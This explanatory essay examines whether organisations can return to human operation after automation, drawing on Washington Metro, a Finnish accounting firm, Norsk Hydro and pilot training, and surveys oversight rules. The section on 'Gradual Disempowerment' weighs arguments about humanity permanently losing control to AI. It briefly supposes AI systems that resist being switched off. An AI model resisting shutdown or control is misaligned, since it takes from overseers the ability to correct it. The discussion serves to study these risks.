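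Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have exaggerated lock-in. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found that the main evidence that a rival keyboard was better than QWERTY came from a Navy study that the rival's inventor may have run himself. A government test in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists. They later argued that lock-in is a real failure only if a better option is known and worth the cost of switching, in which case somebody could usually make money by arranging the switch. On this view, most technologies last because they are good, and a metro that never goes back to drivers has probably made the right choice.

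That is a fair answer to the claim that we are stuck with bad machines, but a railway that depends on an excellent machine can still be in trouble when it fails. The profit motive is also a weak safeguard here, because much of the benefit of a fallback goes to people who don't pay for it.

### The capacity that people can't restore

Suppose an automated metro line runs 28 trains an hour and the best human drivers could run only 20, because people need longer gaps between trains. Going back to human drivers would remove 8 trains an hour, or 29% of the service, even if every driver were in perfect practice.

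The effect of returning to human drivers depends on how much demand has grown since the line was automated. Suppose drivers can run 20 trains an hour, each holding 1,000 people, and 18,000 people an hour wanted to travel at peak times when automation began. In the first week, the line could return to drivers and still carry everyone. Ten years later, 25,000 people an hour want to travel. Drivers would leave 5,000 people an hour on the platforms, or 10,000 by the end of a two-hour peak. If demand then fell to 12,000 an hour, clearing the queue would take another 75 minutes.

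If the railway had only enough drivers for 10 trains an hour, it would lose 18 trains an hour in total. Training more drivers could bring back 10 of them. The other 8 could not run while people did the driving, so retraining alone would not restore the full service.

This does not make the automation a mistake. If demand grew steadily and the line has four peak hours on 250 days a year, it carried about 18 million more trips in those ten years than it could have with human drivers. A month of manual running (20 working days) would mean about 400,000 fewer trips.

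### Washington's Metro, 2009 to 2025

On 22 June 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten station in Washington failed to detect a stopped train. Vantuono (2025), in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, quotes the NTSB's finding that the control system therefore commanded the next train to travel at 55 mph and was still sending that command when the trains collided. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the second train. According to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Audit of Automatic Train Control, Signals and Signal Machines Planning, Inspection, Maintenance* (2021), Metro had developed a better test for such circuits after trouble near another station in 2005 but never made it routine across the network.

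Metro ordered its operators to drive by hand. This switched off the part of the control system that drives the train, but the part that had failed was the one that detects trains and sets a safe speed. IEEE Spectrum's *Washington DC Metro Still On Manual Train Controls* pointed out at the time that the operators were still taking their speeds from the suspect equipment. The order had some value because a person might see a stopped train and brake, though the operator at Fort Totten had braked and still hit the train ahead.

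Washington's return to human operation went only from GoA 2 to GoA 1. It is good evidence that people can go back to driving trains themselves, but not that they could run a busy metro without automatic train detection, which Metro never tried.

Metro could return to manual driving at once because every train already had an operator and working controls. Operators also had some practice, since Metro had used manual driving for long periods before. IEEE Spectrum reported concern about fatigue, because the operators' contract still allowed five hours and 45 minutes at the controls before a break, a limit based on the computer doing most of the driving.

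Sixteen years of manual driving made Metro journeys slower, which was a nuisance for passengers but not a disaster. When automatic driving returned to the Red Line, the end-to-end time fell from 70 minutes to 66, and Metro planned to cut it further to 62, according to *Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025). Metro was also raising its speed limits to the original design speed, so manual driving didn't cause all of the lost time. Sundaram, a director at Metro, estimated that automatic driving at those speeds on all lines would save about $7 million a year, a tiny part of Metro's budget.

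### Why the automation took 15 years to come back

By the time Metro had finished years of repairs to its signalling, automatic driving was no longer a priority. WTOP, a Washington radio station, reported in 2019 that Metro had put other safety and reliability work first. A safety commission official saw little point in investing in an old system whose parts might no longer be made.

The commission's 2021 audit found that retirements, promotions and vacancies had left the train-control departments "devoid of crucial knowledge", with few experienced technicians to teach new ones. Spare parts were scarce. Metro was working to bring back automatic driving but hadn't begun the safety certification its own rules required. Trains magazine reported that in tests in 2023, trains received commands to go faster than intended and ran through stations at full speed.

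WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) describes two operators who used automatic driving before it was permitted. In March 2023, one secretly switched it on, partly out of curiosity and partly "to rest my hands", and the train overran a station by one and a half cars. A year later, the other ran an empty train automatically through seven stations. Controllers in the first case missed the indication on their screens, and the commission concluded that both controllers and operators would need training.

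Metro had kept the ability to drive trains manually but lost much of its ability to run the automation, which is the reverse of what people usually fear. Theories of lock-in still apply, because they concern whatever an organisation has got used to, and by 2019 Metro had got used to manual driving.

The Red Line returned to automatic driving on 15 December 2024. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a board paper from the authority that runs Metro, reports how many trains overran their stopping point in the following months.

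| Period | Overruns, Red Line, automatic | Overruns, system-wide, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

The Red Line's automatic trains overran about one stop in 3,200. For trains driven by hand, the rate was roughly one in 40,000, judging by the number of stops Metro makes in a typical month. WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 5 13 2025* (2025) record that in April the safety commission refused to allow automatic driving with passengers on any other line until Metro had dealt with the problem. The commission said the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025).

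An overrun is mostly an annoyance, since the train carries on and passengers have to come back from the next station. Passing a red signal is far more dangerous. Metro reported three such cases under manual driving by April and none under automatic driving, but the manually driven lines made about five times as many stops. At the manual rate, the Red Line would have had 0.6 cases, so zero was the most likely result even if automatic driving were no safer.

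The commission relented in May, and WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025) announced the full return of automatic operation for 15 June. According to WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025), overruns were still more common than under manual driving in August, when an inspector watched engineers lower the approach speed at one station.

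In April 2026 Metro's board approved a $913 million plan to add platform doors and more automation to the Red Line, and the new system could start running by 2032, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. Ryan (2026), in *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*, reports that the line might then need no train operators, and that their union wants Metro to deal with about $15 billion of repairs first. Metro's general manager says automation doesn't mean fewer staff. The project still faces financial and technical hurdles, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The plan may well be safer, but if the trains no longer have operators, Metro couldn't go back to manual driving as it did in 2009.

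### Accountants who had lost the thread

The best-documented return to human operation in office work took place at a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants used software to track fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, whose value a company writes down over time. Finnish rules allow different write-downs in the accounts and in the tax return, so someone has to reconcile the two. The software did this and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 managers scrapped it to simplify the company's computer systems. The replacement didn't do these tasks, so the accountants had to do them in Excel.

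*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) found that accountants could not do their work by hand after the software that had automated it was discontinued. One had forgotten how, and another had joined after the software arrived and had never learned. Neither could tell the managers what the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one had done. Nobody allocated the differences between two sets of write-downs, and people noticed only months later that the balance sheets didn't match.

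A later account of the case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), shows that the company had foreseen some of this. It had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. The others stopped paying attention in the training sessions because the software would handle any changes. The software could explain its calculations, but they rarely read the explanations. The one expert was unhappy with the managers' decision and then left the company.

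The company called in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors. The accountants worked backwards from the old program's spreadsheets and client records, studied the tax rules, wrote manuals and attended training, which was now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

The evidence is thin in places. Only three people interviewed for the 2018 study had used both systems, and nobody tested their skills before, during or after. The two accounts disagree on how long the company had used the software (seven years or more than ten). But the entries really were missing, clients complained, and the company had to pay for help. The managers also had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

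Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency. The company later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what an organisation still lacks after it withdraws an AI system. The term is useful, but this part of the paper's argument relies largely on older research, including the 2018 study, and adds no new evidence. The paper cites Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as an example, but nobody has published what happened to the recruiters' judgement afterwards.

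This case is the closest one here to general-purpose AI. The accountants' software followed fixed rules, which they could partly reconstruct from its output, whereas a language model has no such rules to recover. A company could ask the model to write down its method before switching it off, but would need someone competent to check that the description was correct and complete.

### Aluminium, crankshafts and stars

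On 19 March 2019, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) spread without warning through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay and ran many plants by hand. Workers used paper orders, and some retired colleagues came back to show them the old methods. A week later, most of the units that press aluminium into shapes were producing 70% to 80% of normal output, but the unit that makes building systems had almost stopped.

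Hydro put the cost for the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $65 to $75 million), including lost sales, repairs and the extra work. Paper instructions worked better at Hydro than they would have at Jaguar Land Rover, because a press can make the same aluminium profile all day from one sheet.

The retired workers' help is heartening but also worrying. They could help because the plants had changed recently enough for them to remember the old way of working, and because someone still had their phone numbers. If the same attack happened twenty years later, there might be no such workers left to call.

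Toyota took precautions without waiting for a failure. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 workplaces in Japan where people did by hand what robots did elsewhere, such as hammering red-hot metal into crankshafts. Toyota wanted workers to keep learning how the process behaves so that they could improve the machines. It said this had cut waste in crankshaft production by 10%, but didn't publish a comparison with lines that had no such training.

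These workshops preserve the knowledge of how to make parts by hand, but not the capacity to replace the machines. Toyota makes around ten million cars a year and couldn't forge the crankshafts for them by hand. If its robots failed, the craftsmen would help to restart and adjust them, which is probably a more valuable skill than manual production in a factory that can stop safely.

The US Naval Academy dropped its course on celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s because satellites did the job far better. It began teaching the subject again in 2015, when officers had become worried about jamming and cyberattacks on GPS. Resuming was easy because the method is in books and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

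The Navy's first new lessons in celestial navigation lasted about three hours, enough to learn the principle but hardly enough to rely on it in a rough sea. A sextant needs a clear sky, and its positions can be off by a mile or more. That is accurate enough to get a ship across the Atlantic but not to aim a missile.

### What made return possible

| Case | Time needed | Cost | Who still knew the work | What people couldn't match |
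|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro | None for the driving | Slower journeys and worries about fatigue | Every train operator | The automatic timetable |
| Accounting company | About two years | Consultants, training and errors in clients' accounts | Some managers and the software's maker | The software's speed |
| Norsk Hydro | Hours to weeks, depending on the plant | About $65 to $75 million, including other losses from the attack | Current staff and some retired ones | 20% to 30% of output in most pressing units after a week |
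| Toyota | Kept the skill throughout | Not published | Master craftsmen | Mass production |
| US Navy | A few hours for basic lessons, much longer for proficiency | Not published | Merchant Marine instructors | The precision of GPS |

The time it took to return to human operation depended more on whether people with the skill were still available than on how advanced the machine was. Metro's operators were already in the cab. The accountants had to rebuild their knowledge while doing the work, even though their software was far simpler than a metro's control system. Every organisation that had lost some skill found somebody who still had it, usually someone who worked elsewhere or had retired.

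People also needed tools to do the work themselves. Metro's trains had controls, Hydro's presses had manual settings and the accountants had Excel. In each case the work could also go more slowly for a while without becoming dangerous. A fly-by-wire airliner in flight can't be run this way, because no pilot can do the flight computers' work, even slowly.

Metro and the accounting company both brought back at least some automation when they could, and Hydro restored its computers. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis, since nobody who had tried both manual and automated operation wanted to stay manual permanently. The accounting manager saw some value in what he called a "return to the roots", but he thought his business's thin profits left little choice but to automate.

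These cases make returning to human operation look easier than it is. Researchers usually can't study a company that went bankrupt because it couldn't work without its software, and an organisation that knows it couldn't go back will seldom try. All the examples are also single organisations, at a time when others still had the missing skills or equipment.

### Could a whole society go back?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the much larger claim that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI rebelling, simply because people keep handing over work and decisions. The evidence for the argument's four main premises varies widely.

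The argument assumes that AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all work, including management and government, and that competition will force organisations to use it. The pressure to automate is real, as the accounting manager's remark about profits shows, but the claim that AI can replace people almost everywhere is a forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt even powerful technology slowly, and that much human work will move towards directing and checking AI. If they are right, societies would have decades to notice the problem and adjust.

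Kulveit and colleagues next argue that institutions look after people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI supplied the labour and most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken. Oil states are a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and reported in 2011 that oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, but it already had strong institutions. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly, since they mostly don't work but still have a great deal of political influence, though they live among relatives and voters who expect to grow old themselves.

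Their third premise is that losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies run by AI could lobby for rules that suit them, and AI-made news and entertainment could make people content with the result. Each link is plausible, and ordinary companies already lobby. But job losses may also lead voters to demand limits on AI while they still have the votes to get them. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger, so I give this premise the least weight.

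The conclusion also depends on the loss being permanent. The cases of return offer some support for this, because Metro had operators, the accountants had the software's maker, the Navy had another academy and Hydro had its pensioners. If every organisation automated the same work at about the same time, eventually no outsiders would be left to ask. A whole society is also in a worse position than one company, which can send its customers elsewhere while it learns.

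Returning to human operation may still be possible even if it is slow and expensive. The nuclear engineers remade Fogbank with few records and hardly any of the original staff. A society could also go back one sector at a time, using AI in the others and even to teach the lost skills. The loss would be permanent only if something stopped people from trying, such as AI systems that resist or a few owners who benefit from the arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly says that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change course. An argument for permanence has to explain how all of these would fail.

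Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected in 2025 that the scenario is unlikely if developers learn to make each AI system reliably do what its user intends, at little extra cost. People could then have AI representatives that warn them of a loss of influence and help them prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because an obedient AI still serves a user who is under pressure to compete. A company director may get honest advice that full automation is bad for society, but automate anyway because a rival will. The disagreement is largely about whether people who understand the problem could coordinate to solve it. People have coordinated well to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but much less well to limit carbon dioxide.

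If each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a 24% chance. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that an argument can be plausible at every step and still more likely wrong than right. The argument still deserves attention, because a 24% chance of a permanent loss would be alarming.

Depending on a technology is different from losing control of it, but much of the public debate confuses them. Modern cities couldn't give up electricity without mass deaths, yet people can still decide who runs the grid, what it charges and how to replace a power station. By the withdrawal test, a society could depend on AI just as heavily and still govern it. It could also lose its say over AI that it could easily do without, if the AI's owners didn't want to switch it off.

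## Measures to keep people able to take over

The organisations that went back to human operation mostly relied on people who happened to still know the work. To avoid depending on chance, a service can pay to keep staff in practice, test them without the machine, and buy equipment that leaves them some of the work. Regulators already require some of these measures for pilots and nuclear operators, but hardly any for companies that use AI.

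### Practice in the cockpit

American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, in an aircraft or a simulator. They must also fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training. The list in FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) includes recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, which the copilots of Air France 447 had never practised at high altitude. Three landings in 90 days is a low requirement. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and Kirchner's study made more than that in a month, and a quarter of them still fell short of the licensing standard.

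Most of the FAA document is non-binding advice. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least occasionally, with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when conditions are suitable, and bad weather, heavy traffic or an inexperienced crew can be a reason to leave the autopilot on. Relief pilots on long-haul flights may hardly fly, so airlines should make sure they get a turn at the controls. The FAA also wants less predictable tests, because pilots know the standard exercises well. One suggestion is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from a controller.

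According to the FAA, pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight. They can't practise flying a whole flight by hand with passengers on board, because the rules require automatic altitude-keeping at the heights where most jets cruise. Only a simulator can give them hours of hand-flying at 35,000 feet, and few airlines would use simulator time that way.

The European regulator, EASA, gave similar non-binding advice in a 2013 safety bulletin. EASA also lets airlines adopt ICAO's newer training scheme, in which instructors grade manual control of the flight path as a separate competency. The United States presented its own draft guidance to ICAO's member states in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*.

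Airlines that restrict hand-flying have some good reasons. Hand-flying takes up much of one pilot's attention and gives the other more to set and check, which matters near a busy airport. The autopilot also follows a narrow path more exactly. Pilots told surveyors that they also avoid hand-flying because the airline's software flags their deviations. An airline could easily remove this obstacle by not holding small deviations against crews who had announced a practice approach.

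Nobody knows how much practice pilots need. The FAA warns airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month "unless based on validated scientific evidence", and the studies of pilots only compared people who happened to fly more or less often. Leonidov proposes a programme of practice in simulators and on regular flights, with mathematical models of how flying skill fades. An airline would still have to randomly assign pilots different amounts of practice to find out how much they need.

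In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed it excellently, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. The monthly group had only 26 people in the final analysis, and those who kept it up may have been unusually keen. Chest compressions are also much simpler than flying an approach. But the trial is good evidence that a yearly refresher can be too infrequent for a skill that people seldom use.

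An airline can afford more simulator practice. Giving 5,000 pilots one extra four-hour session a year, in pairs, would take 10,000 simulator hours. At an assumed $500 an hour, that would cost $5 million, or $1,000 a pilot, plus pay for the pilots' and instructors' time.

### Drills without the machine

Competent people can still fail as a crew if nobody knows who should switch the machine off or where the paper forms are, and tests of technical skill don't reveal such gaps. Google has run company-wide disaster drills since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who directed them, wrote in 2012 that staff in one exercise needed fuel for a data centre's generators and didn't know how to get emergency spending approved.

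In 2022 an AI system controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. A 2026 proposal would have plants that use such AI prove that their staff can run a unit for 72 hours without it. Written rules would list the conditions for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, and the operator at the console could do so without asking anyone. Staff would then have to stabilise the unit within a set time, perhaps 30 minutes. Afterwards the AI would return only as an adviser, while people kept running the unit and compared their decisions with its advice.

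Independent safety equipment would shut the unit down if pressure or temperature went too high, whether or not the AI was working. The 72-hour test is therefore mainly about whether the plant can keep producing. That matters a lot for a water company and less for a plastics factory, which can usually stop.

Passing a drill means little unless the drill measures the right things. The table gives invented targets for the metro line in the earlier example, which runs 28 trains an hour automatically and could run 20 with drivers.

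| Measure | Possible target | How the drill could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | Drivers moving trains within 15 minutes | Staff knew the date and were waiting in the cabs |
| Capacity kept | 20 trains an hour | The drill took place when few passengers were travelling |
| Endurance | Three days with normal rest | A two-hour drill used only the best shift |
| Errors | No more signals passed at red than on lines with drivers | One drill is too short for rare errors to appear |

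By the second measure, British controllers kept about 15% of their flight-planning capacity in August 2023.

A single pass is also weak evidence. If a plant passes one drill a year for ten years, its chance of failing the next could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If twenty similar plants shared all their drill results, including any failures, two passes at each plant in a year could lower that limit to about 7%.

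Drills on a live service can hurt people. On 30 March 1967, a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed in New Orleans while its crew practised landing with two engines at idle, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Airlines now do such training in simulators. A metro can reduce the risk by switching from automatic operation to drivers early on a Sunday, but its staff then practise with long gaps between trains and half-empty platforms. It seems sensible to start in a simulator, then move to quiet hours, and to try a busy period only if an unplanned failure would be much worse than the drill.

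### Interfaces, spare equipment and suppliers

Designers can also leave people part of the work during normal operation. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, and the harm appeared mostly when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This suggests letting the machine sort and display the data while a person chooses the action. The work is then slower or less accurate when the machine would have chosen correctly.

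Making people think before they see the answer can also help. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to decide for themselves first or wait for the AI's advice relied less on wrong advice than people who simply got an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so staff who can choose their interface will probably choose one that doesn't make them decide first or wait.

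*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most detailed official advice on AI in factories and utilities. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued it in December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. It recommends that operators learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear, and that every process using AI be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control. It also advises buyers to ask suppliers for equipment that runs without a constant internet connection, and for the right to switch AI features off.

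Ordinary automation is often the more useful fallback, because it can take over the full workload immediately. But operators have to keep it installed and maintained, and keep the engineers who understand it. A second AI supplier costs less to arrange, but it helps mainly with outages and cancelled contracts, not with wrong answers.

### Remote help for robotaxis

The Waymo and Baidu stalls gave regulators a reason to ask how many people support a robotaxi fleet. China's transport ministry had already issued guidelines in December 2023 that allow taxis with nobody on board only in areas that the city government approves, and only with at least one remote safety operator for every three cars.

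In the earlier example, eight people took more than six hours to handle simultaneous help requests from 1,000 cars. At the Chinese ratio, 334 people would be on duty and would clear the queue in nine minutes. Covering those posts day and night would take around 1,700 employees, which removes much of the saving from not employing drivers. The extra staff also couldn't help cars that have lost their connection or can't carry out the operator's instructions.

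A California law passed in 2024 and in effect since 1 July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to keep an emergency telephone line staffed at all times. When emergency officials mark out an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The law does not specify how many remote assistants a company must have. A car that has frozen in a junction may also be unable to follow a direction to leave.

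Both rules predate the stalls. A better rule might require companies to demonstrate how quickly they can clear stalled cars. A company could cut the network connection to 50 cars on a quiet night, with staff nearby, and record how long it takes until none of them blocks a lane. The company could meet the target with more remote staff, more recovery crews, or cars that pull over by themselves. The last option is probably cheapest for a large fleet.

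### What the law asks of people

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. *Article 14* requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so people can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them safely. Overseers must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

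Someone can meet all of these requirements without being able to do the machine's work. Suppose an overseer sees that an AI is mistiming a city's traffic lights and presses the stop button. The city has met its duty even if nobody there can still plan the timings, although stopping the system safely is only the first step of the fallback. A regulator might read "competence" more broadly, but the article ties it to overseeing the system.

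The amending law of July 2026, known as the Omnibus, postponed these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also softens a general duty to train staff about AI. Employers must support such training but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

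The oversight duty also has gaps in transport. The critical infrastructure category includes road traffic, electricity, gas, heating and water, but not railways or air traffic control. Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists the EU's laws on rail equipment and motor vehicles among the product laws. These laws, like those on aviation, belong to a group for which the amended Act applies only a few articles, and Article 14 isn't one of them. White & Case report that machinery has now joined this group. Any similar duty for AI built into trains, cars, aircraft and factory machines has to come from each sector's own rules.

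Even on the roads, whether an AI is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the test in the European Commission's draft guidelines a "narrow gateway". The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, treats an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic to improve its flow, partly because traffic systems can function without such a tool.

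That reason resembles the withdrawal test, but the answer can change once traffic grows to the level the tool allows, as could happen with the FAA's SMART tool. Nothing in the Commission's example would prompt anyone to reassess the answer after such growth.

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommend training to maintain them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. But their guidance is voluntary, and they don't specify how often staff should practise or what they should be able to do. Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University argues in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* that infrastructure needs more than a person "in the loop". He recommends manual overrides and stress tests of the AI,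 but doesn't include practice for the people who would use the overrides.

Older rules already require more. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts (or five twelve-hour shifts) each quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. European banks must test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year, and must have plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions.

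| Rule | Binding? | What it demands | Tests whether people can do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US training rules for airline pilots | Yes | Recent landings and hand-flown manoeuvres | Yes, mostly in simulators |
| FAA advice on hand-flying | No | Regular practice on ordinary flights | Recommends it |
| US licences for reactor operators | Yes | Regular shifts and a yearly operating test | Yes, for running the plant with its normal controls |
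| EU rules for banks' computer systems | Yes | Tested continuity and exit plans | Tests the plan more than the people |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 for critical infrastructure | A competent person who can override and stop the system | No |
| CISA guidance | No | Manual skills kept up alongside AI | Sets no test |

### When a second machine is the better backup

Keeping people ready to take over may not be worth the risk or the money. Suppose airlines had pilots fly one more approach in ten by hand, or 3.5 million a year, and each of those approaches carried an additional one-in-10-million risk of a fatal crash. This would cause about one more fatal crash every three years. The practice would have to prevent more crashes than that to be worthwhile, and no study shows whether it would. Simulator training doesn't add this risk, which is a good reason to expand it first.

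Keeping idle staff is also expensive. A driverless metro line that kept 150 drivers in reserve at €60,000 each would spend €9 million a year. If it needed them for only one week in ten years, it would have paid €90 million for that week of cover, and the drivers still couldn't run the full timetable. The same money might pay for a second control centre with its own power supply, which could keep the full timetable running.

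The choice between a human and a machine backup depends largely on the chance that a person fails to take over in time and on the beta factor, the share of the main machine's failures that also disable a machine backup. If the beta factor is lower than the person's chance of failure, the machine is the better backup, as long as it rarely breaks down by itself.

Automation probably handles false airspeed readings better than pilots do. Nearly all of Casner's pilots followed a false reading in the simulator. When the usual probes fail, some newer airliners can estimate their speed within seconds from other sensors, such as those that measure the angle of the airflow. Blocked probes don't affect that estimate. Airbus took a similar approach with the A320's flight controls, which use two kinds of computer with different processors and separately written software.

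A human reviewer is often a better check on a language model than a second model is. At the beta factor of nearly 0.6 estimated earlier for leading models, a reviewer who caught half of the first model's mistakes would do better than a second model. That advantage will shrink if new models make less similar mistakes, or if reviewers lose the knowledge they need.

A machine backup also changes which human skills are worth paying for. People still have to notice when both machines are wrong, stop the service safely and find the fault. In the British flight-planning failure, an engineer who recognised the problem would have helped more than staff who could type in flight plans faster. Where people could never run a service at full capacity, more of the training budget should probably go to diagnosing and restarting the machine than to doing its work by hand.
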